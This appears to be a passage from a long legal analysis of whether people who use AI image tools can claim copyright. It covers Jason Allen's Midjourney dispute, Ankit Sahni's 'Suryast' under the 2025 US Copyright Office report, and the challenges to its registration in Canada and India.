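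Their evidence on control comes largely from Midjourney's own instructions to users. Midjourney recommends short prompts, warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, and explains that the program randomises whatever the user leaves out. The record also includes sample outputs. A prompt for a white bunny with low ears and a happy mood produced several bunnies with raised ears and at least one that looked unhappy. A prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour.

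Most of these samples came from short prompts by other people, so they do not prove what Allen's prompts could do. Allen is in a weak position to object, because he kept his wording secret. The lawyers also argue that words can never specify every element of such a complex image, and Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses or the position of the lights.

Much of this argument would not work against Sahni. The lawyers argue that, because of randomness, the prompter did not determine the expression, but the published method behind RAGHAV should produce the same picture from the same inputs. They also acknowledge in a footnote that Allen's case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. A government victory would therefore not settle how the law treats people who use those models.

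### Cameras, selection and adoption

The government accepts that someone can be an author without making the work by hand, and that using a machine does not rule out copyright. But it argues that the camera cases depended on what the photographer contributed. In *Burrow-Giles*, the photographer posed the sitter, chose the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. The government sees nothing comparable in Allen's description of his prompts.

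They also point out that a photographer does not own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), the First Circuit held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the piggyback pose of a father and daughter, their clothes or the church behind them. Allen had cited *Harney* to argue that lucky photographs can be copyrighted, but the judges noted that the case did not involve a chance moment, so it does little to support his argument. It does show that a photographer can have a limited copyright in a photograph of a scene he did not stage.

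Allen based his adoption argument on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about mezzotint engravings of old paintings. The Second Circuit suggested that a copyist startled by thunder into making an accidental variation could adopt it and claim copyright. The government calls this passage a side remark and says it applies to a person's own accidents, not to expression that came from somewhere else. This distinction is sound because the startled engraver's hand still made the mark, while Allen approved a picture that Midjourney had generated. Allen conceded that selecting a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

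Selection can count as authorship when a person arranges many pieces. Kristina Kashtanova used Midjourney to illustrate a comic book, "Zarya of the Dawn". The Copyright Office cancelled her original registration when it learned about the AI, but issued a new one covering her text and her selection and arrangement of the text and images. The Ninth Circuit had earlier protected the Urantia Papers on the same principle. Allen, however, chose a single image and wants copyright in what it shows.

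The government also objects that Allen hardly mentions the disclaimer requirement in his motion, and asks the judge to treat this as a concession that he had to disclaim any substantial material he did not create. Even then, the judge would have to decide who created the Midjourney image, because Allen has nothing to disclaim if he is its author.

### Where the three cases stand

It is unclear exactly when briefing in the Colorado case ended. The Artificial Inventor Project dates Allen's reply to 16 January 2026, but that is the day the government filed the motion he was replying to. The court's rules ordinarily allow 21 days for a response and 14 more for a reply, which would put the last brief around 20 February. It may have come later, since the government had taken almost five months to answer Allen's motion. Law360's timeline showed no decision by June 2026, and there is no confirmed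 report of one since.

| | Thaler | Allen | "Suryast" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the human supplied | Nothing creative, according to his application | At least 624 prompts, choices among the outputs, and Photoshop edits | A photograph, a painting to imitate and a style strength value |
| Author named | The Creativity Machine | Allen | Sahni and RAGHAV at first, then Sahni alone |
| What he disclaimed | Nothing | Nothing; he refused to exclude the Midjourney image | Nothing; he claimed the whole picture |
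| Stage reached | Over: he lost on appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined the case on 2 March 2026 | Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial; no confirmed ruling | Complaint filed on 8 May 2026; no reported ruling |

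## Does a photograph that remains visible make its taker an author of the AI output?

The Copyright Office now treats the photographer as an author, but only of the part of the output that still shows the photograph. In January 2025, thirteen months after the Review Board turned down "Suryast", the Office wrote that a person who puts their own copyrightable work into an AI program is the author of whatever remains perceptible in the output. That would probably make Ankit Sahni the author of the building's outline and the composition, but not of the colours or brushstrokes. The Board's refusal is hard to reconcile with this position, although Sahni weakened his case by claiming the whole picture.

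### What the Office wrote about prompts, inputs and edits

The U.S. Copyright Office explained in a report when it believes AI output can be copyrighted. It had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI and copyright, about half of them on this question. Courts do not have to follow the report, but it is the Office's fullest account of how it interprets the law.

The Office concluded that a prompt alone does not give its writer enough control to be the author of the output, at least with the programs generally available at the time. To illustrate, it prompted Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long list of photographic terms. Gemini drew the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood". It also supplied a breed and pose that the prompt had not specified, and put a human hand on the newspaper. When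 the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Office did not accept this for today's programs, though it might if users gained much more control.

The Office also wrote that the issue is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". This limits how much it helps Sahni that RAGHAV, if it follows its published method, always returns the same picture from the same inputs. A jukebox also plays the same song each time a customer presses the same button, but that doesn't make the customer the song's author.

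The U.S. Copyright Office treats prompts differently from inputs that are people's own works. It calls these works expressive inputs, and one of its examples is an artist who uploads an original illustration and has the program change the colours. Such inputs contribute more than an idea, because the program starts from expression a person has already created. If the person's work is perceptible in the output, the Office wrote, "they will be the author of at least that portion of the output". The Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), lists this as one way a human author can determine enough of an output's expression.

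Sahni's photograph is an expressive input, while the style strength value is a setting. "The Starry Night" is expressive too, but the expression is Van Gogh's, so for Sahni the painting worked more like an instruction about style.

Commentators have overstated both what the Office's wording protects and what it excludes. IP & Media Law Updates takes it to cover "creative selections perceptible in AI outputs" and counts Sahni's choice of Van Gogh's style as one. The Office said that a person's "works of authorship" must be perceptible, and it separately recognised the creative selection or arrangement of material within the output. Choosing a style is neither. The law school note *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) correctly observes that an applicant with an expressive input must still disclaim the AI-generated elements, but then concludes that no generated output is protectable, however the AI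 helps. That conclusion is too broad, since the Office accepts copyright in the human part of an output and sometimes in the arrangement of the whole.

People can also become authors through what they do with AI material after it is generated. The Office's examples include the comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" and a Midjourney tool that lets a user mark part of a picture and regenerate only that part. The Office wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Whether the result is creative enough depends on the case, but arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. Sahni combined one photograph with one style, so this basis for authorship would not help him much even if a style counted as an element.

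### "Rose Enigma" and "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

The Office's main example of an expressive input is "Rose Enigma", by Kris Kashtanova, the artist behind "Zarya of the Dawn". Kashtanova drew a mask-like face in pen, with roses growing from the head, and gave the drawing to the image generator Stable Diffusion with a prompt asking for a photorealistic young cyborg woman. They also used a separate tool to control the viewer's perspective, according to the Center for Art Law's *A Rose Enigma* (2023), and put "roses" in several sets of brackets to make the program give the word more weight. Like Sahni, Kashtanova was running a test case, and said the goal was to educate the Office about the uses of AI.

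Stable Diffusion turned the line drawing into what looks like a photograph of a three-dimensional face. The Office still found the drawing "clearly perceptible" in the output. It pointed to the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed "any non-human expression", including the realistic modelling of the nose, lips and rosebuds, and the lighting and shadows in the background.

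The Office registered the picture but added a note limiting the claim to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is clearly perceptible and "separable from the non-human expression". The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Originality in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the effect as protecting only the part of the output that includes the input.

The Office must have used "unaltered" to mean that the drawn shapes and positions survived, and "separable" to mean that a viewer can tell them apart from the realistic surface. The words can't have their everyday meanings here, because Stable Diffusion redrew the whole face and nobody could detach the outline of the mask from its shading. On that reading, the outline of Sahni's building is about as separable from its brushstrokes as the outline of Kashtanova's mask is from its shading.

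Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" by generating a surreal portrait and then inpainting it roughly 35 times, each time marking a region of the picture and having the program generate new content for it. The Office first refused to register the picture, but registered it on 30 January 2025, the day after it released the report, once Keirsey had shown it a time-lapse video of his work. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not any of the generated pieces alone.

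Keirsey did his creative work after the program had started generating, while Kashtanova's drawing came before. Like Kashtanova, Sahni did his creative work beforehand, and he changed nothing in the output, so "Rose Enigma" is the precedent that fits his case. Sahni had no video of 35 edits to show the Office, as Keirsey did, but he had an original picture of his own to find in the result, which Keirsey did not.

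### Does the refusal fit the report?

The best argument that the two decisions conflict is that the Board's reasoning would also have barred registration of "Rose Enigma." The Board set aside Sahni's photograph because he had fixed it separately before running RAGHAV, and then found no human authorship in what the app added. Kashtanova had also fixed the drawing on paper before running Stable Diffusion, and the Office registered the picture because of that drawing. If an examiner had set the drawing aside, the main human contribution left would have been the prompt, which the Office considers insufficient.

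The two decisions also rest on different tests. The Board asked whether Sahni had controlled how RAGHAV made the picture. For expressive inputs, the Office asks whether a viewer can see the person's work in the output. Someone can pass the second test with little control over the program, because they created the expression before the program ran.

The Office compares the copyright in an output like "Rose Enigma" to copyright in a derivative work, which covers only what the later author added. But the copyright in "Rose Enigma" covers the old drawing and excludes the new rendering, which is the reverse of an ordinary derivative work. The Board had applied the ordinary rule to "Suryast" and excluded the photograph because it was old.

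The timing is also awkward for the Office. The registration of "Rose Enigma" is dated 21 March 2023, and registrations take effect when the application arrives, so the Office apparently already had Kashtanova's application when it refused "Suryast" for the second time that April. The Center for Art Law still described the "Rose Enigma" claim as pending on 8 December 2023, three days before the Board's letter.

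In a footnote to the report, the Office distinguished "Suryast" on the ground that the output "did not clearly show" Sahni's photograph. The footnote cites the last pages of the Board's decision, but the Board made no such finding there. It referred to the photograph's "expressive elements that also appear in the Work" when it rejected them as a basis for registration. The Office also wrote in the footnote that RAGHAV was trained on "The Starry Night", whereas Sahni had told the Office that he supplied the painting as the style image. A judge comparing the two pictures could well find the building and sky easy to recognise.

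The Office's better replies are that Sahni may register his photograph by itself, that a claim to a derivative work needs new human authorship, and that he asked to register the whole image.

The Office's offer to register the photograph would protect nearly all the expression that Sahni supplied, but it doesn't explain why the Office treated his work differently from Kashtanova's. Kashtanova could presumably have registered the drawing by itself too, and the Office still registered the output. The rule about new authorship doesn't explain the difference either, because it would have excluded the drawing.

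Unlike Kashtanova, who disclaimed what Stable Diffusion had added, Sahni argued that his three choices made him the author of all of "Suryast". No part of the report supports that argument. An examiner who applied the report to Sahni's claim as he presented it would also have refused to register the brushstrokes as his.

The refusal's result therefore fits the report better than its reasoning does. The Board could have told Sahni to disclaim the colours and brushwork, as the Office had told Jason Allen to disclaim his Midjourney image, but its letter records no such offer. The Board ruled instead that the photograph's surviving elements could not support a registration. The government may have trouble defending the refusal as a dispute about disclaimers, because a court judges an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave when it made it.

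The government can add that one registration does not oblige the Office to grant another. Under the Office's practice manual, examiners must judge each work individually, without comparing it to earlier registrations. This rule answers the argument that one picture is as creative as another, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that the Office used two different legal rules for human works that people had put into AI programs.

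### The picture element by element

The table breaks "Suryast" into the five features Sahni claimed before the Board, with the style split into the choice, the colours and the brushstrokes. Sahni's position comes from his statements to the Board and from the complaint as quoted by PetaPixel. The last column applies the report assuming the photograph is perceptible in the picture, which the Office disputes.

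| Element | Who supplied it, according to Sahni | Who supplied it, according to the Board | Result under the 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset | Sahni, by photographing it | RAGHAV controlled whether and where it appeared | Sahni's for its place in the composition; nobody owns the idea of a sunset |
| Clouds | Sahni, by photographing them | RAGHAV controlled whether and where they appeared | Sahni's where the photographed shapes are still visible |
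| Building outline | Sahni, by photographing it | RAGHAV controlled whether and where it appeared | Sahni's, as seen from his viewpoint |
| Sky filling the upper two thirds | Sahni, by framing the photograph | No separate answer; RAGHAV controlled placement | Sahni's |
| Colours | Sahni, by choosing a style with that palette | RAGHAV | Nobody's; he must disclaim them |
| Brushstrokes | Sahni, by choosing a style with broad, curved strokes | RAGHAV | Nobody's; he must disclaim them |
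| Choice of style | Sahni | Sahni, but it is only an idea | Sahni's choice, but not protectable |

Sahni's strongest elements are the building's outline and the sky filling two-thirds of the frame. They closely resemble the outline of Kashtanova's mask and the position of its features, which the Office accepted. The clouds are the most doubtful element, because they are mostly soft gradations of tone, which style transfer tends to replace with strokes. A viewer might still recognise a bank of cloud, but not the particular cloud he photographed.

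The U.S. Copyright Office's Board was right that Sahni did not control the colours, and partly right that he did not control which elements appeared, since a heavy style setting can erase small shapes. It was probably wrong that he did not control where they appeared, because style transfer keeps the photograph's layout. RAGHAV calculated the final position of every edge, and Sahni could not adjust any of them, but in that sense a photocopier also controls where the words go on a copied page. People would ordinarily attribute the position of those words to the original page, and they can attribute the position of the building to Sahni's photograph for the same reason.

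Even if the judge in Los Angeles treats this as a question of fact and defers to the Board, the company can still draw another argument from the report. Kashtanova did not have to prove control over each rosebud's final position. The Office compared the drawing with the output and found the same arrangement in both.

### Is RAGHAV like a camera?

The comparison with cameras goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony, a New York portrait photographer, had taken a picture of Oscar Wilde, and a lithographic company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a machine reproduces what is in front of it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, citing Sarony's choices of pose, costume and lighting. It left open whether copyright could protect an ordinary photograph taken without such preparation. Courts have since protected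 most ordinary photographs, relying on choices such as angle and timing.

Sahni's photograph easily meets that standard. It is harder to say whether using RAGHAV was like using a second camera. Sahni chose what to give RAGHAV, and his arrangement appeared in the output, just as the arrangement Sarony put in front of his camera appeared on the plate. This similarity supports Sahni's claim to the composition.

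Sahni's photograph does not support his claim to the brushstrokes, even if it remains visible in the output. If Sarony's camera had added a coat that Wilde never wore in the studio, Sarony would still have been the author of the pose and the lighting, but he could hardly have claimed the coat because he pressed the shutter. RAGHAV's brushwork is closer to the coat than to the pose, since it was not in the scene Sahni photographed.

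In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo define authorship as conceiving a work and executing it, and treat even advanced machines as "little more than faithful agents" of the people who design or use them. On that view, RAGHAV's execution could count as Sahni's, but he would still need to have conceived the picture in enough detail to be its author. The theory also allows for claims by whoever built and trained the machine, in this case the engineer Raghav Gupta.

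The Dutch copyright scholar P. Bernt Hugenholtz also criticises the Office as too strict. He finds enough creative control in how people plan a work and edit it afterwards. Sahni planned his picture by taking the photograph for it but did no editing, so he has only one of the two kinds of control Hugenholtz looks for.

### A filter, or a commissioned painter?

The filter comparison works best if one imagines turning up the style strength gradually. At the lowest setting, the output would be almost identical to the photograph, and everyone would recognise Sahni's expression in it. At a high enough setting, the photograph would disappear and he would have nothing to claim. In between, his visible contribution shrinks gradually, with no setting at which the building's outline suddenly stops coming from his photograph. It therefore makes little sense to treat everything above the lowest setting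 as if he had contributed nothing.

The Office can reply that a lightly filtered photograph is registrable because of the underlying photograph, so Sahni should register that. But photographers commonly submit the edited picture, not the file the camera first saved. The report allows this with AI tools too, since using AI to enhance human expression does not limit copyright. The Office wrote that whether a system assists a person or replaces their creativity depends on how someone uses it, "not on its inherent characteristics". RAGHAV did both in the same picture, keeping Sahni's composition and adding brushwork that he never designed.

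The Office prefers to compare AI programs to commissioned artists. It cites *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), in which a charity had the idea for a sculpture about homelessness and hired James Earl Reid to make it. The Supreme Court treated Reid as an author, and the D.C. Circuit had said the charity's detailed suggestions and directions were not enough to make it a joint author. The Office also cites *Sullivan v. Flora* (2019), in which the Seventh Circuit upheld a jury's finding that a client was not a joint author of illustrations, though the client had supplied rough outlines and sketches.

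These cases are strong evidence against Sahni's claim to the whole of "Suryast", but much weaker evidence against his claim to part of it. If he had hired a human painter to copy his photograph in the manner of Van Gogh, the painter would own the brushwork. Sahni would still own the photograph, including whatever expression the painter had copied from it, and the painter would have needed his permission. If RAGHAV replaces the painter, nobody owns the brushwork, but there is no obvious reason for Sahni to lose his share.

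Suppose Sahni had let a friend run the photograph through RAGHAV with the same painting and the same number. The friend would have done everything that Sahni did with the app. Yet under the analysis in *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works* (2026), someone who has non-exclusive permission to use another person's work and adds no creative expression does not appear to own anything in the output. Sahni's claim therefore depends on his having taken the photograph rather than on his use of the app.

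### Originality in the Ninth Circuit

Ninth Circuit law makes it hard for the company to win by presenting "Suryast" as an ordinary derivative work. The main case is *Entertainment Research Group v. Genesis Creative Group* (1997), about inflatable costumes of advertising characters such as the Pillsbury Doughboy. The costume maker had turned flat drawings into wearable three-dimensional figures, changing their proportions and texture. The court required that the additions be more than trivial and that a copyright in them not affect the rights in the original characters. The costumes failed this test because most of the changes were made to fit a human body, and viewers would see only the familiar characters.

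The changes in "Suryast" are far from trivial, but the test requires that an author made them. If the judge counts only what Sahni added after taking the photograph, Sahni contributed only the choice of a famous style and a number for how strongly to apply it. The Ninth Circuit would probably find that insufficient, as the Board did.

The concern behind the second question hardly applies to Sahni. The court did not want costume makers to be able to obstruct the owners of the characters. Sahni took the photograph himself, so a copyright in "Suryast" would not threaten another photographer. It could interfere with other people's use of "The Starry Night", but disclaiming the style and brushwork would deal with that.

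The company therefore needs the judge to count the photograph toward authorship. It can argue, as Sahni did before the Board, that taking the photograph and running the app were stages in making one work. *Alaska Stock v. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt* (2014) may also help somewhat. The Ninth Circuit held that a stock agency had registered individual photographs by registering the collections that contained them, because it owned the photographs' copyrights. A registration can therefore cover earlier material that belongs to the claimant. But each photograph in those collections remained whole, so the case does not settle what happens when a program has repainted one.

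The government's best Ninth Circuit case may be *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000). Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*, wrote and translated some of the dialogue. The court accepted that he had contributed copyrightable material but held that he was not an author of the film because he had not controlled it. It based this control requirement partly on *Burrow-Giles*, which describes an author as a person who superintends the work. The government could argue that Sahni contributed expression to "Suryast" without becoming the author of the picture as a whole.

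But Aalmuhammed was claiming authorship alongside other people who had controlled the film, and the court did not want to give a share of it to everyone who had helped. No other person claims authorship of "Suryast". The case is a good argument against Sahni's claim to the whole picture, but it does not show that he lost the copyright in his own photograph by using it.

### What a limited registration would cover

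A registration modelled on "Rose Enigma" would name Sahni as the author of the photographic expression still visible in "Suryast". He would have to exclude the AI-generated colours, brushstrokes, texture and shading from the claim, and would be wise to exclude anything taken from "The Starry Night" because it is in the public domain. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* advises applicants to use Kashtanova's disclaimers as a guide.

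The hardest entries would be those where both sources contributed to the same element. The edge of a cloud, for example, might follow the photograph for most of its length and then turn into a swirl. Sahni could not identify exactly which parts were his, but Kashtanova did not do so either, and a general exclusion of non-human expression was enough in that case. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality*, criticizes the Office for having no workable method for finding human authorship in such mixtures, and proposes one that requires each human contribution to be traceable in the work and backed by records. Sahni's photograph is a strong record of his contribution because anyone can compare it with the output.

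The registration would be most useful against someone who sold prints of "Suryast". A print reproduces the building, the framing and the arrangement of the sky along with the brushwork, so the seller could not defend the sale by arguing that nobody owns the brushwork. In *Russell v. Price* (1979), the copyright in the 1938 film *Pygmalion* had lapsed but George Bernard Shaw's play was still protected, and the Ninth Circuit held that the owners of the play's copyright could stop a company from renting out copies of the film. Since "Suryast" contains the photograph much as the film contained the play, Sahni could probably bring the same kind of claim with a registration of the photograph alone.

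Sahni could not stop someone from taking a new photograph of the same building at sunset and running it through RAGHAV with the same painting. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), a photographer sued over a picture that Nike had staged to resemble his famous shot of Michael Jordan leaping towards a hoop. The Ninth Circuit ruled against him because Nike had used the idea of the pose but made its own choices about the details. The new photographer at sunset would also choose her own position, moment and framing, and differences in the weather would further distinguish her picture from Sahni's.

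A designer could also copy the colours and strokes of "Suryast" onto a picture of a harbour without infringing. If someone cropped out a patch of sky and sold it as wallpaper, Sahni would have to show that the photographed clouds were still recognisable in it, and he would probably fail if the patch was mostly swirls.

Protection for the composition might be narrow even where it applied. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a sculptor of glass jellyfish could not claim copyright in the animals' natural features, and that any copyright in his own arrangement would protect only against virtually identical copies. Anyone may likewise depict sunsets, clouds and the sky in its usual position. Selling exact prints of "Suryast" would infringe even a narrow copyright, but using it as a loose reference for a painting might not.

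It is hard to predict how a court would treat copies between those extremes, because the Ninth Circuit is reconsidering how it compares works. Its existing test has an extrinsic part, which compares the works' objective features after removing whatever copyright does not protect, and an intrinsic part, which depends on whether ordinary viewers would find the works' overall impressions similar. The extrinsic part would exclude the Van Gogh style, but that style dominates the overall impression of "Suryast", so a jury might find two pictures similar because of brushwork that Sahni had disclaimed.

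In June 2026, the court agreed to rehear *Sedlik v. Kat Von D*, in which a tattoo artist copied a photograph of the musician Miles Davis onto a client's skin. A jury found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph, and a panel upheld the verdict in January. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026), 11 judges will rehear the case in the last week of September and consider whether to keep the two-part test. The case matters for "Suryast" because a tattoo, like a style transfer, keeps a photograph's subject and layout but renders them in a different texture. If the judges make it easier to prove copying in such cases, a registration limited to Sahni's composition would be worth more.

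## What happened to the same image in Canada and India?

Canada and India both registered "Suryast" with the RAGHAV app as Ankit Sahni's co-author, but neither registration is good evidence that an app can be an author. In Canada, a computer issued the certificate without anyone looking at the picture, and the legal clinic CIPPIC has asked the Federal Court to cancel it. India's Copyright Office later tried to withdraw its registration, and there are conflicting accounts of what happened next. India's Registrar of Copyrights issued the most informative ruling in August 2026, in a different AI case in which Sahni was one of the lawyers.

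### Canada's automatic certificate

Sahni obtained Canadian registration number 1188619 on 1 December 2021, the same day he applied in the United States. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office (CIPO)'s online system generates a certificate as soon as an applicant submits the form. CIPO does not accept copies of the works it registers, and it told CIPPIC that it "DOES NOT VERIFY OWNERSHIP" or any other detail on the form.

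The certificate therefore records only what Sahni entered. It names him and the "RAGHAV Artificial Intelligence Painting App" as authors, both at the same address in India, and him alone as owner. Even so, under section 53(2) of Canada's Copyright Act, a court presumes that a registered work has copyright and belongs to the registered owner until someone proves otherwise. An American certificate can create a similar presumption, but only after an examiner has considered the claim.

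Howard Knopf, a Canadian lawyer who was once CIPPIC's lead outside counsel, thinks the presumption is worth little. In *Fair Dealing Week 2026* (HPK, 2026), he pointed out that anyone can buy a certificate for $63 and quoted a 2021 Federal Court decision that certificates "may not be strong evidence" of copyright or ownership.

Law firms nevertheless reported that Canada had recognised an AI as a co-author, and CIPPIC cites their articles as evidence that the registration misleads people. CIPPIC itself overstates CIPO's role when it writes that CIPO "will grant copyright" to works with non-human authors, since CIPO only records claims. Sahni's lawyers at Deeth Williams Wall wrongly write that registration exists automatically once a work is created. Copyright does, but someone has to apply for registration.

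### Who may challenge the registration?

CIPPIC first asked CIPO to correct the entry. CIPO declined and suggested that it seek legal advice. CIPPIC also wrote to Sahni and his American lawyer, but neither replied. On 8 July 2024, CIPPIC applied to the Federal Court in *CIPPIC v. Sahni* (T-1717-24) under section 57(4) of the Copyright Act, which lets the court remove or correct an entry at the request of the Registrar of Copyrights or "any interested person".

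CIPPIC asks the court to declare that "Suryast" has no copyright and to delete the registration. If the court finds that it does, CIPPIC asks it to declare Sahni the only author and remove RAGHAV's name.

CIPPIC argues that it counts as an interested person because it has worked on copyright and technology for two decades. Parliament widened the wording in 1993, when it replaced "any person aggrieved" with "any interested person". Canada's Trademarks Act limits a similar phrase to people who are or may be affected by an entry in the register, but the Copyright Act has no such limit. Alternatively, CIPPIC asks for public interest standing. Canadian courts can grant this to a group with a genuine stake in a serious issue if its lawsuit is a reasonable and effective way to bring the issue to court. CIPPIC says nobody else will sue, because "Suryast" infringes no one's rights.

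Sahni takes no position on standing, but his lawyers object that CIPPIC left the Registrar out of the case, leaving an individual who is not qualified to practise law in Canada to defend the whole registration system. They also ask the court to defer to the Registrar's decision to issue the certificate. Knopf calls their assertions about the Registrar "frankly bizarre" because a computer took the fee and issued the certificate without anyone making a decision.

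Knopf is just as critical of CIPPIC. He reads the cases to mean that an interested person is someone such as an author, an owner, a licensee or a person disputing ownership, and that finding an issue interesting is not enough. He also cites *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), in which the Supreme Court of Canada refused to make a declaration about copyright guidelines without a live dispute between the parties. He wonders how adversarial this case is, since Sahni accepts CIPPIC's background facts and the court files show no cross-examination. He would rather wait until Sahni sues someone for copying the picture.

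The lack of a live dispute is a serious objection to the declarations CIPPIC wants, but a weaker one to correcting the register, because section 57(4) does not mention infringement and the disputed entry exists. The court could remove RAGHAV's name without deciding how much of "Suryast" belongs to Sahni, or dismiss the case for lack of standing without discussing authorship.

### Skill and judgment

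In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an original work must come from an author's skill and judgment. Skill means using knowledge or practised ability, and judgment means evaluating possible options by comparing them. The effort must be more than trivial or mechanical, but the work need not be creative, whereas the American test in *Feist* requires at least a little creativity.

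CIPPIC argues that neither Sahni nor RAGHAV met this test. It compares RAGHAV to the publisher of a Yellow Pages directory, which lost a 1997 case after sorting a telephone company's data by the industry's ordinary rules. It contrasts Sahni with the designer of a sports building's steel structure in *Lainco* (2017), who reached a distinctive look by trial and error. CIPPIC calls Sahni's contribution "a trivial and mechanical act" because he picked a photograph, a very popular painting and a number.

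Sahni's lawyers answer that he exercised skill and judgment in framing the photograph and choosing the other inputs. They say the RAGHAV app also exercised skill and judgment by "actively making decisions" about colours, brushstrokes and shade.

The claim about RAGHAV fits the Canadian definition poorly because judgment involves comparing options. The published method behind RAGHAV calculates one picture in a single pass, without comparing it with anything. The network did learn from comparisons during training, but its developers set up that training before Sahni supplied his photograph.

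Sahni's own contribution is harder to dismiss. CIPPIC says he supplied only ideas, citing *Kantel v. Grant* (1933), which held that someone who suggests ideas without contributing to a work's form is not a joint author. His lawyers reply that the photograph is "a tangible expression of an idea", and they are right. CIPPIC does not explain why giving the photograph to an app would turn it into an idea. If the photograph's building and framing are still visible in "Suryast", Sahni contributed to the picture's form. But his lawyers go too far when they also list "The Starry Night" as tangible expression he contributed, since that expression was Van Gogh's.

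Sahni's lawyers may also have conceded more than they intended. They accept CIPPIC's "background facts", and CIPPIC's statement of facts includes the assertion that Sahni "admits that he did not control the expression of the output". They do not say whether this assertion is one of the background facts, though they later dispute that he contributed only ideas.

Sahni's lawyers also argue that chance does not rule out copyright. Their examples include Jackson Pollock's thrown paint and T-shirts that an artist dyes on a spinning disk. These examples support Sahni's authorship more than RAGHAV's. Pollock is considered the only author of his paintings even though he did not control where every drop landed, and the spinning disk is not credited as an author of the shirts.

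### Must an author be human?

No Canadian court appears to have decided whether an AI can be an author. CIPPIC says the Federal Court of Appeal settled the question in *P.S. Knight v. Canadian Standards Association* (2018), where Justice Mary Gleason wrote that expression "invariably is the product of a human mind". The case was about copying an electrical safety code that people had written, so her remark supports CIPPIC's argument but does not settle the question.

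The wording of the Act is better evidence, because it measures most copyright terms by the author's life and refers to an author's citizenship and residence. It also gives authors moral rights, which protect their reputation and their connection to a work. The Supreme Court of Canada has explained that these rights treat an artist's work as an extension of the artist's personality.

Sahni's lawyers reply that "nowhere does the Copyright Act say that an author must be an individual". Their main example is film, for which the Act recognises a "maker" that can be a company and sets a copyright term that need not depend on anyone's lifespan. They conclude that copyright can begin with someone other than a human.

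Section 5(1) of the Act, which CIPPIC reprints, weakens this argument because it sets separate criteria for a film's author and its maker. The author's criteria are citizenship and residence. The maker's are the location of its headquarters "if a corporation", or citizenship and residence "if a natural person". Parliament therefore mentioned corporations when it meant to include them, as it did for makers. RAGHAV is neither a corporation nor a natural person, so it could not even qualify as the maker of a film. The lawyers' heading describes makers' rights only as "akin to authorship".

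Even a human painter in RAGHAV's position might not qualify as a joint author. Canadian law requires that joint authors' contributions not be distinct, but Sahni's lawyers describe the app's contribution as "distinct and independent" from his.

The lawyers also point out that the Federal Court requires litigants to declare AI-generated content in documents written for a case, and that Canada's Trademarks Opposition Board has a similar rule. They see these rules as recognition that a lawyer who uses AI is not the only author. But having to disclose a tool does not make it an author, and the lawyers accept that whoever files the document remains fully responsible for it.

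Their strongest argument is that nothing in the Act takes copyright away from a work because its author used AI. That supports a claim by Sahni, but it does not show that RAGHAV can share it. They say any change to the law is for Parliament, and note that Britain, Ireland and New Zealand have legislated on who is the author of computer-generated works. Under those laws, the author is the person who made the necessary arrangements, so RAGHAV would not be an author there either. Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’* (2026) reported that the word "copyright" does not appear in Canada's 50-page AI strategy, so Parliament may not act soon.

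### The music publishers' middle position

In June 2026 the Federal Court allowed a music industry association to intervene, and the association filed its submissions on 15 July. According to Music Publishers Canada (2026), the association agrees with CIPPIC that only a human can be an author, but also accepts that a person can have copyright in a work made with AI's help. It wants judges to look at how each creator used AI and how much skill and judgment they contributed. It also wants Canada's approach to be consistent with other countries'.

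Under this approach, RAGHAV could not be an author, but Sahni still could. In its announcement, the association does not say whether he contributed enough to qualify. A judge who followed its advice would have to decide whether the skill used in taking a photograph counts towards a later picture, the same difficulty the Review Board faced in Washington. The association's members may prefer a flexible rule because songwriters may use AI for part of a song and still want copyright in the whole song.

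Both parties ask, as a fallback, for a declaration that Sahni is the sole author. Sahni wants it if the court rejects RAGHAV as an author, and CIPPIC wants it if the court finds that the picture has copyright. Sahni's lawyers write elsewhere in their argument that he "cannot claim to be the sole author", which contradicts their fallback. Courts allow alternative arguments, but to grant this one the judge would have to reject the lawyers' own description of who did what.

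CIPPIC asked for a hearing on 28 July 2025, according to Knopf's account of the docket. In April 2026, CIPPIC reported that the parties were still waiting for a date. As of early December 2026, no hearing date or judgment appears to have been published.

### India's registration and the notice of withdrawal

India registered the picture before Canada did. Managing IP reported the registration in August 2021 and described it as India's first to recognise an AI tool as the co-author of an artwork. The Indian Copyright Office sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal on 25 November, apparently in 2021, according to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*. If that is the right year, this was six days before Sahni applied in Canada and the United States, again naming RAGHAV as an author.

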